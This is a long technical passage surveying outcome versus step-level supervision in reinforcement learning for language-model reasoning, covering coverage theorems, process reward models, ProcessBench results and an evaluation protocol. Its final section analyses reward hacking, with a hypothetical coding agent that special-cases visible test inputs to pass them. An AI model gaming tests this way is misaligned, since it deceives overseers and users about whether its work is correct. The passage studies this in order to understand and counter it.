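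Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $d^{\text{off}}$ is the same probability for the policy that collected the data. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures state-action coverage, and a small value means that every state-action pair $\pi$ visits appears reasonably often in the data. In the worst case, learners given every step reward also need a number of trajectories proportional to $C_{\text{sa}}$. Learning from totals alone therefore increases the number of trajectories needed by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

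The obvious proof would need trajectory coverage, which compares the probabilities of whole trajectories and can be exponentially worse. A hypothetical agent task shows why the weaker condition is enough. The agent downloads a file by route 1 or 2, then analyses it by method X or Y. Both routes produce the same file, and the total reward is the sum of a reward for the download and a reward for the analysis.

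| Route | Method | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.5 |
| 1 | Y | 0.7 |
| 2 | X | 0.6 |
| 2 | Y | not in the data |

Method Y is worth 0.2 more than X, and route 2 is worth 0.1 more than route 1, so the missing total must be 0.8. The step rewards remain unknown, because route 1 and method X could be worth 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.4 and 0.1, and the predicted total for every combination would be the same. The learner can therefore rank policies correctly without recovering a reward for each step.

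The general proof uses the same idea. Let $f=r-\hat r$ be the error in the fitted step rewards, where $r$ is the true reward function. The fit makes the sum of $f$ small along the trajectories in the data, but a large positive error early on could cancel a large negative one later. Suppose, however, that many trajectories pass through the same state. Any way of reaching that state can precede any way of continuing, so if the error before it or after it varied much, the totals would vary too. Both parts must therefore be nearly constant, and they still cancel when a new policy combines them differently. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. Jia and colleagues call the result the change of trajectory measure lemma, where $f(\tau)$ is the summed error along trajectory $\tau$:

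$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)^2]\lesssim H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}[f(\tau)^2].$$

If the data policy independently picks route 2 and method Y with probability 10% each, a policy that always picks both has a state-action coefficient of 10 and a trajectory coefficient of 100. With 20 such choices, the state-action coefficient is still 10, but the trajectory coefficient is $10^{20}$.

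*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that learning from trajectory totals alone takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, up to logarithmic factors, when each step reward lies between 0 and 1 and coverage is good. By their account, this is $H$ times as many trajectories as learning from step rewards takes. Their hardest case has deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

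Both papers extend their results to preferences between whole trajectories. This extension adds a factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$ to Jia and colleagues' bound, which also covers DPO. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, and the factor is about 110,000 when $V_{\max}=5$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, so the data barely distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

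### When the state is the whole text

The file example works because two routes lead to the same state. In text, every prefix is a separate state with only one history, so no other trajectory can help separate the error before that prefix from the error after it.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that when tokens are actions, state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage, because the last state contains the whole trajectory. Their bounds are more useful in areas such as robotics, where different histories can end in the same state. For text, if training makes every token of a 1,000-token response 1% more probable, the whole response becomes $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times more probable, and the number of chains the bound requires grows in proportion.

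Step rewards would not necessarily do better, because the guarantees for learners that receive them contain the same coefficient. When it is large, both guarantees are too weak to guide a choice between outcome data and step rewards. The coefficient is also pessimistic, because a neural network treats similar texts alike. Ren and Xie point out that one could replace it with a measure of coverage for only the functions the learner might fit, and that this measure could be much smaller.

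### When totals cost exponentially more

The offline theorem takes the data as given, while *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own. Its algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions it fits and the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage coefficient of the best possible dataset for all the candidate policies at once. This number of episodes is within a factor of about $H$ of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The offline recipe, which fits the rewards first, can fail here because a wrong reward model may keep the learner away from the states that would correct it, so the online algorithm fits rewards and values together.

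In some constructed problems, learning from total rewards alone takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. Each problem has two steps, the learner knows how actions change the state, and $d$ hidden numbers determine the rewards. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With only total rewards, coming within 0.1 of the best policy takes a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

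A simplified version shows why learning from the total reward can be harder than learning from the reward for each step. The learner picks a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and $x$, between −1 and 1, measures how well it matches a hidden direction. The reward is $(1+x)/4$ for the first step and $(1-\min(x,\tfrac12))/4$ for the second. The first reward rises with $x$, so the learner can use it on every attempt to tell whether it is getting closer. The total is exactly ½ until $x$ exceeds ½, so it gives no such guidance until a guess lands near the hidden direction. With 100 dimensions, a random guess does so about once in 20 million attempts.

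The result is exponential in the number of hidden parameters, while the chain length stays at two, so it does not show that long reasoning chains are exponentially hard. It also does not contradict the positive theorem, which requires good coverability, because no single dataset can cover exponentially many directions well.

Ren and Xie prove a gap that grows exponentially with chain length when step rewards multiply instead of adding up, so that the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds. With 20 steps, two actions per step and one right action each time, only about one in a million random trajectories succeeds. The state-action coverage coefficient is still only 2, because each right action appears in half of the data. Recording in the state whether every step so far was right, and giving the whole reward at the end, would make the reward additive. But the coverage coefficient would then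 become $2^{20}$, because almost no trajectories reach the last step without a mistake.

A competent model does much better than this worst case. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 steps right in 36% of attempts, so the outcomes contain plenty of information.

### How the signal fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) uses the $\chi^2$-divergence to measure how much of a step's effect is still visible in the final answer. For success rates $p$ and $q$, it equals $(p-q)^2/\big(q(1-q)\big)$, so rates of 60% and 40% give 0.17.

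Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the states that a sound and a faulty version of step $t$ produce. Emadi assumes that each later step shrinks the divergence to at most a fraction $\eta<1$ of what it was. The outcomes then differ by at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. When that number is at most 1, telling the two versions apart takes at least

$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where $\epsilon$ is the sum of the two error probabilities that the trainer accepts. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, the furthest a step can be from the end before $n$ outcomes are too few to judge it:

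$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With a million outcomes, $\Delta^2=0.1$ and $\eta=0.9$, the horizon is about 109 steps. It falls to 32 steps at $\eta=0.7$ and grows to about 11,500 at $\eta=0.999$. Doubling the number of outcomes at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps, because the horizon grows only logarithmically with the number of parallel rollouts.

Emadi also argues that correlation limits the benefit of rollouts, but this limit does not apply to the estimate at a single fork. On grade-school mathematics problems, rollouts of the same problem had a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 of them were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Rollouts of one problem correlate across a dataset because some problems are easier than others. Separately sampled continuations of one fixed prefix are independent, as Emadi assumes elsewhere in the paper.

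The result depends on $\eta$ being below 1, which is a demanding assumption. It fails for raw text because different prefixes always remain different. Emadi therefore groups texts into semantic states, such as "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". The current state must determine the odds of the next one, regardless of wording or earlier history. Any two states must also have some chance of leading to the same next state. If the next-state distributions of any two states share at least a proportion $\alpha$ of their probability, then $\eta\le1-\alpha$.

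For a reasoning model, this means later steps must keep repairing old errors or adding new ones. A model that carries a wrong number through to the end and makes no other mistakes preserves the signal perfectly. Splitting the states more finely can always satisfy the first condition, but it tends to remove the overlap that the second requires.

Emadi tested the fading itself only on artificial chains with a known $\eta$. Emadi also cites Kazemnejad and colleagues as evidence that value networks cannot judge early steps, but they found that the networks' errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the theory predicts the strongest signal.

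Emadi reaches a different conclusion from Jia and colleagues because they make different assumptions about coverage. Emadi notes that when any step of a long chain may fail, the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the chain's length, so the equivalence theorem does not apply.

### What a fork removes, and what remains

Comparing two steps from the same prefix removes the variation that earlier steps cause. If half of all prefixes succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, fixing the prefix lowers the variance of the outcome from 0.25 to 0.09, so a trainer needs 2.8 times fewer samples for the same precision. With rates of 60% and 40%, the variance falls only to 0.24, because nearly all of the randomness comes after the prefix.

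A fork does nothing about the steps between the branch and the answer. In an invented model, a chain is either on track or off track, and each later step switches it from one to the other with a probability of 5%. A trainer forks the chain at a step that puts one branch on track and the other off track:

| Steps after the fork | Success, on-track branch | Success, off-track branch | Continuations per branch for two standard errors |
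|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.4% | 32.6% | 15 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 43.9% | 134 |
| 50 | 50.3% | 49.7% | about 75,000 |

The gap shrinks by 10% per step, which corresponds to $\eta=0.81$. Emadi credits VinePPO with reducing the effective depth of a chain. But VinePPO's continuations run through every later step to the final answer, so the gap still shrinks, even though they estimate it with less noise.

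Adding a check before the end shortens the distance. Under Emadi's assumptions, a 100-step chain with a 32-step horizon needs at least three intermediate checks, and even spacing is best when every step loses the same share of the signal. A unit test on a finished function or a proof checker run on a lemma could serve as such a check. These checks are a sparse form of process supervision and need far fewer labels than marking every step.

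### Learning to judge steps from verdicts

The theorems so far concern training a model to solve problems. Outcome data could instead train a verifier that judges reasoning chains. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) states that training a verifier this way takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as training it with step labels, where $n$ is now the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The gap exists only if different models can reach the same answers through different steps. Guo points out that this ratio is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which allows polynomial factors.

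However, the printed bounds do not support the ratio. For $T$ examples and a complexity measure $d$, the error is at most $d\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ with step labels and at least $d\,n\ln T/T$ with outcome data. Setting both bounds to the same target error gives nearly equal values of $T$. Guo also concedes that the absolute bounds are not useful at practical data sizes.

The measured ratio is more informative. On competition problems whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo reports that outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as step supervision. But each step-labelled example contains about 14 labels, so step supervision used about three times as many labels in total. If a program can check answers almost for free, outcome supervision could easily be cheaper.

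Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to read a solution, think about it, label every step and judge the final answer. Only the final judgement earns a reward. They prove a lower bound on how much information the model's thinking, $Z$, must contain about the true step labels, $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y)\ \ge\ h(D)-h(P_e)-h(D\mid Y).$$

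$D$ is whether the solution is right, and $P_e$ is the model's error rate in judging that. The entropy $h$ measures uncertainty in bits, and every term except $h(P_e)$ is conditional on what the model can tell before it starts thinking. If the model can tell nothing beforehand, half of the solutions are right, and its judgement is wrong 5% of the time, the first two terms give 0.71 bits. When the step labels fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero and the guarantee is the full 0.71 bits. If instead 30% of the solutions with a faulty step still reach the right answer, and the labels do not show which ones, the guarantee falls to 0.08 bits.

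The bound cannot exceed one bit, because the outcome is a single yes or no. Locating one error among 16 equally likely steps takes four bits. A model can therefore satisfy the bound by detecting that there is an error without locating it. The model may still learn to locate errors, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### Errors that outcomes cannot reveal

In the equivalence theorems, step rewards add up to the final reward. If a mathematics problem is rewarded only for the right answer, the true step rewards are zero except at the last step, so including them adds no information to a dataset of totals. In Emadi's account of reasoning, by contrast, the steps are conditions for the final reward, and a chain with an invalid step cannot succeed.

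Human labels follow neither rule, since a person would mark the wrong count in the counting problem as a mistake even if the chain later corrects it and earns the full reward. Jia and colleagues list catching such mistakes as an advantage of process supervision, but the step rewards in their theorem do not represent these mistakes. Fan and colleagues raise the same objection to labels based on sampled continuations.

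Even with more data, outcome comparisons cannot always identify an incorrect step. If the model always corrects the error later, the estimated difference in outcomes at the divergence point converges to zero. That is the correct advantage for training, but it can't be used as a step label because it doesn't reveal the error.

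## Checking branch credit against step-by-step labels

A claim that branch credit is "comparable to process supervision" can refer to any of three tests:

1. Locating errors: the method reads a finished chain and names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none.
2. Selecting solutions: the method scores N solutions to one problem, and the top-scoring one counts as the answer. This is called best-of-N.
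3. Training: the method's scores serve as rewards, and the test is how well the trained model performs.

A method can be better at selecting answers than at finding errors, or the reverse. A scorer that recognized right answers without checking the working would select perfectly, but it could not tell the bad subtraction from the sound multiplication in the museum chain. A perfect error finder could do worse at selection because it would reject right answers that rest on flawed steps, and best-of-N counts those answers as right.

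Real systems show the same split between choosing solutions and locating errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested an outcome reward model and a process reward model, each with 72 billion parameters. The two were nearly equal at choosing among eight solutions, averaging 68.9% and 69.3% right answers. At locating errors, the outcome model scored 38.9 out of 100 and the process model scored 78.3.

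A reward model's ability to locate errors doesn't predict training results well either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same kind of step labels. One only outputs judgments, and the other also explains each judgment. The judgment-only model was better at locating errors, scoring 67.5 against 65.7. But when each was used as the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the explaining model led to better results on all six benchmarks, averaging 47.4% against 44.1%. Ordinary answer checking gave 43.9%. During this training, both reward models gave one verdict on the whole response, so the gain does not come from localized credit.

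The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also finds that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selection, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### The experiments with human labels

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2022, with a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They measured wrong final answers and, among the right ones, the share with at least one wrong step. In the table, every method picks its answer from 96 samples:

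| Training | How it picks the answer | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
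| Reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer accuracy hardly depended on the kind of supervision, but the quality of the reasoning did. Training directly on final answers left nearly twice as many flawed solutions as training to imitate human-written ones. Training against a reward model removed most of that difference, even though the reward model had learned only from final answers. The last two rows are effectively tied: raters checked 200 solutions per method, so 3.4% and 3.8% are about seven and eight solutions. The 3.4% would be 6.8% if one rater's objection were enough to count a solution as flawed, and 0 if both raters had to object.

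The outcome reward model's predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The museum chain suggests a possible reason. The line "24 × 6 = 144" gets the label "wrong" in a failed chain and "right" in a successful one. If 70% of the chains containing it succeed, the best prediction is "right", which is also what a person would say. Uesato and colleagues suggest instead that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in domains where wrong steps often lead to success.

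In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human step labels to train a process reward model (PRM) on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat their outcome reward model, which did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

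The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A smaller experiment does. Lightman and colleagues had the large PRM stand in for human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's judgment of each step;
- the large PRM's judgment of the solution as a whole;
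- a check of the final answer.

Training on step judgments gave the best selection among 500 solutions at every training set size, and training on whole-solution judgments beat training on answer checking. The gap between step and whole-solution judgments measures the benefit of knowing where the error is, while the gap between whole-solution judgments and answer checking measures the benefit of catching solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

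Both outcome conditions gave every token of a solution the same label, which is the uniform credit that a fork is meant to improve on. Step labels beat these uniform labels for selection, but none of the three conditions used branch credit, so the experiment doesn't show where a comparison of continuations would fall between them.

### Labels made from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps automatically, using a method that many later projects adopted. From the end of each step, a model called the completer finishes the solution several times (eight in their main dataset). A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. A soft label is the share of attempts that do. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels.

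Math-Shepherd checked its labels against hand annotations of 160 GSM8K steps. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the annotations 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, because a wrong step had more chances to reach the right answer through luck or a later correction. The soft labels kept getting closer to the annotations as continuations were added. The completer did worse when its training data left out the problems under test, so agreement may be lower than 86% on new problems.

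The labels measure the value of a prefix rather than its correctness, and they err in both directions. Take the counting problem again and add a harder version, in which the later steps succeed only 5% of the time even after the right count:

| Version | Line | Success rate | Chance of a "correct" hard label, 8 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 (right) | 60% | 99.9% |
| Original | 41 (wrong) | 40% | 98% |
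| Harder | 42 (right) | 5% | 34% |
| Harder | 41 (wrong) | 3.3% | 24% |

The label depends far more on the difficulty of the problem than on whether the line is right. No cut-off on the success rate would separate right lines from wrong ones across both versions, because the wrong line in the original version succeeds eight times as often as the right line in the harder one.

Comparing branches at the fork removes much of this problem. In both versions, the wrong line succeeds two thirds as often as the right one, and that ratio is the repair rate. Evidence against continuation labels therefore counts mostly against applying one threshold to every prefix, and only partly against comparing branches. However, the comparison needs many more continuations on hard problems. In the harder version, separating success rates of 5% and 3.3% by two standard errors takes about 1,150 continuations per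 branch, compared with 48 in the original.

The labels worked well for selecting solutions. Choosing from 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for each problem, the PRM picked a right answer on 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to differences between the Llama models' solutions and the GPT-4 solutions that the human labels describe.

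### The direct comparison

A fair test of error location needs human labels on solutions from many models. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions from twelve models to problems in GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step, if any. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed.

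The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the method identifies exactly the right step, and the share of sound solutions it passes. A method that passes every solution therefore scores zero.

The labels also show that, among solutions with right answers, at least one step was wrong in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues were therefore right to warn about generalizing from grade-school problems.

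Zhang and colleagues, who share several members with the team behind ProcessBench, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on continuation labels, a model's judgments and human labels:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | F1, all | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
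| Judgments by Qwen2.5-72B, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Humans (Lightman and colleagues) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

On the new data, continuation labels worked best for selecting answers, while human labels were by far the best for locating errors, with less than a third as many samples. The selection test barely separates the methods, since their scores differ by at most 1.6 points and none beats majority voting at 66.2%.

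The pattern across problem sets fits the counting example. Continuation labels did best on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the new continuation data passed only 54% of the sound solutions, which is expected if sound steps on hard problems are often labeled "wrong". The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem. It passed 95% of the sound solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

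Only the second and third rows of the table use the same solutions, so the 6-point lead of the model's judgments over continuations cannot come from differences in the data. The human labels cover different solutions to different problems, so part of their 16-point lead over continuations could come from the data.

The gap is widest where the final answer is right but the reasoning is flawed, as in 521 ProcessBench solutions. Judging by the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in about 19 of these, and one trained on human labels in about 174. In each of these solutions, the model reached the right answer after making the error, so other continuations from that point will often reach it too.

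Zhang and colleagues got their best results by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the judging model agreed on the location of the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these solutions located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judging model's judgments. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which uses the same filter, scored 73.5 without any human step labels, compared with 56.5 for the human-labelled PRM and 61.2 for the judging model. The two sources make different mistakes, so a location they agree on is more likely to be right. Continuations miss errors that the model writing them repairs, and a judge misses errors that sound plausible.

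### Locating errors from final answers alone

A third approach uses neither continuations nor a judge. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the rule that a chain is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. Their PRM reads a chain and outputs an error probability $p_t$ for every prefix, meaning the probability that something has gone wrong by step $t$. It then pools these into one probability for the whole chain:

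$$\hat p=w_1p_1+\dots+w_Tp_T,\qquad w_t\propto\exp(p_t/\alpha).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, the weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and a lower temperature $\alpha$ gives the largest probabilities more weight. Training compares $\hat p$ with a single label for whether the final answer was wrong. Suppose the PRM gives the four prefixes of the museum chain probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.70. The pooled value is 0.80 at $\alpha=1$ and almost 0.90, the maximum, at $\alpha=0.2$.

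Using the maximum would follow the rule exactly, but it failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole chain, so the PRM learned to score that one and gave meaningless values to the rest. A high temperature has the opposite drawback of penalizing every part of a failed chain, including its sound opening.

The method can locate errors because correct early steps also occur in successful chains. If the PRM gives "24 × 6 = 144" a high error probability, its training loss rises on every successful chain that contains the line. Comparisons at a divergence point work on the same principle, but here the comparison is spread over a whole dataset and depends on the network giving similar lines similar error probabilities.

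Jia and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, only the true labels minimize the expected loss. The theorem requires a limit on how often a sound prefix appears in wrong chains relative to right ones. For a prefix that leads to a right answer with probability $v$, this ratio is $(1-v)/v$. It is 0.43 after the museum multiplication but 19 after the right count in the harder counting problem, so hard problems are difficult for this method too.

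They trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions, ignoring the continuation labels, and compared the result with a PRM trained on those labels:

| Starting model | Continuation labels | Final answers with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 40.2 |

With the Qwen model, Jia and colleagues' method reached an F1 of 40.2 without generating any continuations, almost matching what Zhang and colleagues got from 860,000 continuation-labelled samples. Zhang and colleagues' PRM with human labels, which started from the same model, scored 16 points higher. Jia and colleagues chose the temperature by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so step labels played a small role in their method. On selection, their method averaged 55.2%, against 53.8% for continuation labels and 50.2% for majority voting.

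In another experiment, pooling came close to full step supervision when each chain was labeled by whether human annotators had found any wrong step in it, even if its final answer was right. Final answers may therefore be weaker labels mainly because a chain with an error can still reach the right answer, and less because they don't show where the error is. However, most of the annotation in that dataset stopped at the first wrong step. If the training chains also ended there, any error would always be in the last step, and the whole-chain label would partly reveal its location.

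The newest ProcessBench results found for this comparison are from September 2026. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) scored 9.2% higher than a PRM with step supervision in the same set-up, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. The strongest PRM overall was still the one Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025.

A model that reasons about each step before judging it can do much better than any of these PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024. Current models are far stronger, so someone who needs correctness labels should probably have one of them check the steps before running continuations.

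### Step labels as training rewards

There is less evidence for the third test. Wang, Li and colleagues used their continuation-trained PRM to give a reward after every step and compared this with a single reward from an outcome reward model. With step rewards, Mistral-7B rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. With the single reward, it reached 31.3% on MATH and 81.8% on GSM8K. They did not train a model with human step labels for comparison.

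In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single reward per response gives individual steps the wrong credit. They had a language model judge every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

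They then trained models with a checklist for each problem. A judge ties each checklist item to a step, and only that step's tokens receive the item's reward, on top of the usual reward for the final answer. This raised average accuracy by 3.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points for Qwen3-32B, compared with adding up the checklist into one score per response. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The method also normalizes rewards differently, so localization may not explain the whole gain.

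These results support giving different steps different rewards, but Xie and colleagues' rewards come from a judge that reads the steps. The tree methods that train on branches have mostly been compared with GRPO. None of the experiments above trains one model on fork credit and an otherwise identical model on human step labels, so they don't establish that the two are equally useful for training.

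### A protocol for measuring agreement

Anyone with a branching method can measure how well it locates errors before training on it. ProcessBench already supplies the chains and the human labels:

1. Divide the chains into three groups. There are 1,700 with a wrong answer, all of them flawed, 521 with a right answer and a flawed step, and 1,179 that are sound.
2. Fix the continuation policy, normally the model to be trained. Most of the chains come from other models, so repeat part of the test on chains that this model wrote.
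3. Sample continuations from the problem alone and from the end of every step but the last. Subtract neighbouring success rates to get each step's advantage. With 64 continuations per prefix, the whole benchmark takes about 1.6 million.
4. Name the first step whose advantage falls below a fixed negative threshold, and report "no error" if there is none. Set the threshold on one problem set and test on the other three. Also try the ratio of neighbouring success rates, which depends less on difficulty.
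5. Report exact matches, guesses that come too early, guesses that come too late, and missed errors, separately for right-answer and wrong-answer chains. Report the share of sound chains that pass.
6. Break the results down by number of steps within each problem set. Harder problems have longer chains, so pooling the sets would confuse length with difficulty.
7. Compare with a PRM trained on human labels, a strong model that reads the steps, and a rule that always names the same early step. The last is a serious baseline, because most first errors in ProcessBench come early.

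If the success rate is near one half and the threshold is two standard errors, noise alone makes the method reject about one in six sound eight-step chains. But with 64 continuations, the method would still flag the wrong count in the counting problem only about one time in five, because writing 41 lowers the chance of success by 0.1. It would almost never miss the museum slip, which lowers the chance of success by 0.6.

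Disagreements with the human labels need sorting by cause before anyone counts them as failures. Sampling fresh continuations shows which ones are noise. The rest are repaired errors and dead ends, which count against a method only if it claims to check reasoning. A method that measures value well would show low agreement with the labels on the 521 right-answer chains and high agreement on the wrong-answer ones.

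ProcessBench has too few long solutions to show whether branch credit matches step labels on long chains. Its solutions average five to nine steps, and only about 190 of the 3,400 have 15 or more. Annotators also often disagree on hard problems. The first three all named the same step in only 48% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A test on the long chains of current reasoning models would need new labels from several annotators per chain, and should report the annotators' agreement with one another alongside the method's agreement with the labels.

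## Testing whether localized rewards reduce reward hacking

Whether branch credit makes reward hacking less likely depends on what the model exploits. The model can exploit the final verifier, as with the lookup table that passed a compiler's visible tests, or a learned step scorer, which may give high marks to trivial or irrelevant lines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies these targets more finely, from surface features such as length and politeness to test files and logs. Two categories are enough here because comparing finished branches relies on the final verifier and needs no step scorer.

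### The same reward in a different place

Suppose a coding agent has found a bug and is about to change the program. An honest fix passes the visible tests 50% of the time. Code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs passes 95% of the time. The trainer finishes each branch once:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the exploit passes | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 |
| Only the honest fix passes | 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 |
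| Both pass or both fail | 0.50 |

Half the pairs tie, and 95% of the rest favour the exploit. Sampling more continuations only increases confidence in the wrong result. Six continuations per branch are enough for the gap of 0.45 between the branches to equal two standard errors, compared with 48 in the counting problem.

Fork credit cannot correct a verifier that rewards cheating, because it only redistributes the verifier's reward. The advantages in a chain add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, so if the verifier rewards a cheat, some step has to receive the credit. Accurate localization gives it to the step that starts the cheat. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), also explains that weighting a step by the final reward or by its advantage optimizes the same objective, with different amounts of noise.

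If the agent special-cases the tests in 10% of its attempts, the value of the prefix is 0.545 and the exploit has an advantage of +0.405. With the log-odds of the exploit as the only parameter, the average update is +0.04 whether it is weighted by the final reward minus the value or by the true advantage. The true advantage lowers the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.11, so the agent learns the exploit slightly more reliably with better credit assignment. By the time the agent special-cases the tests in half of its attempts, the pass rate has risen from 54.5% to 72.5%, while honest passes have fallen from 45% of attempts to 25%.

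A preference loss can exaggerate the difference. If the trainer discards ties and fits DPO to single steps from this fork, the exploit wins 95% of the pairs, and at $\beta=1$ its odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. An agent that special-cased 10% of the time would then do so 68% of the time. Maximizing test passes under the same KL penalty would raise the rate to only 14%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the paper, a hack is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The lookup table could be a hack in one world, while in another a lookup table is exactly what the user wanted and the honest fix is wrong. The verifier accepts and rejects the same responses in both worlds, so the training records are the same. A rule that uses only those records therefore cannot guarantee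 fewer hacks without losing correct responses, since what reduces hacks in one world reduces correct responses in the other. Sampling continuations from a fork and scoring them with the same verifier only adds entries to these records, so the limit still applies.

This is a worst-case result. A trainer who already knows that lookup tables are usually cheats can do better, but that knowledge comes from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues get such information from audits, which check whether some of the accepted responses are actually correct. They prove that a correction based on audits can make hacks less likely and correct responses more likely if it outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. In their experiment with a language model, ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

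### When the argument fails

The average updates are equal when the trainer measures true advantages under the current model, at prefixes the model reaches, and follows every branch to the final reward. Practical methods often break one of these conditions, which can make hacking more or less likely.

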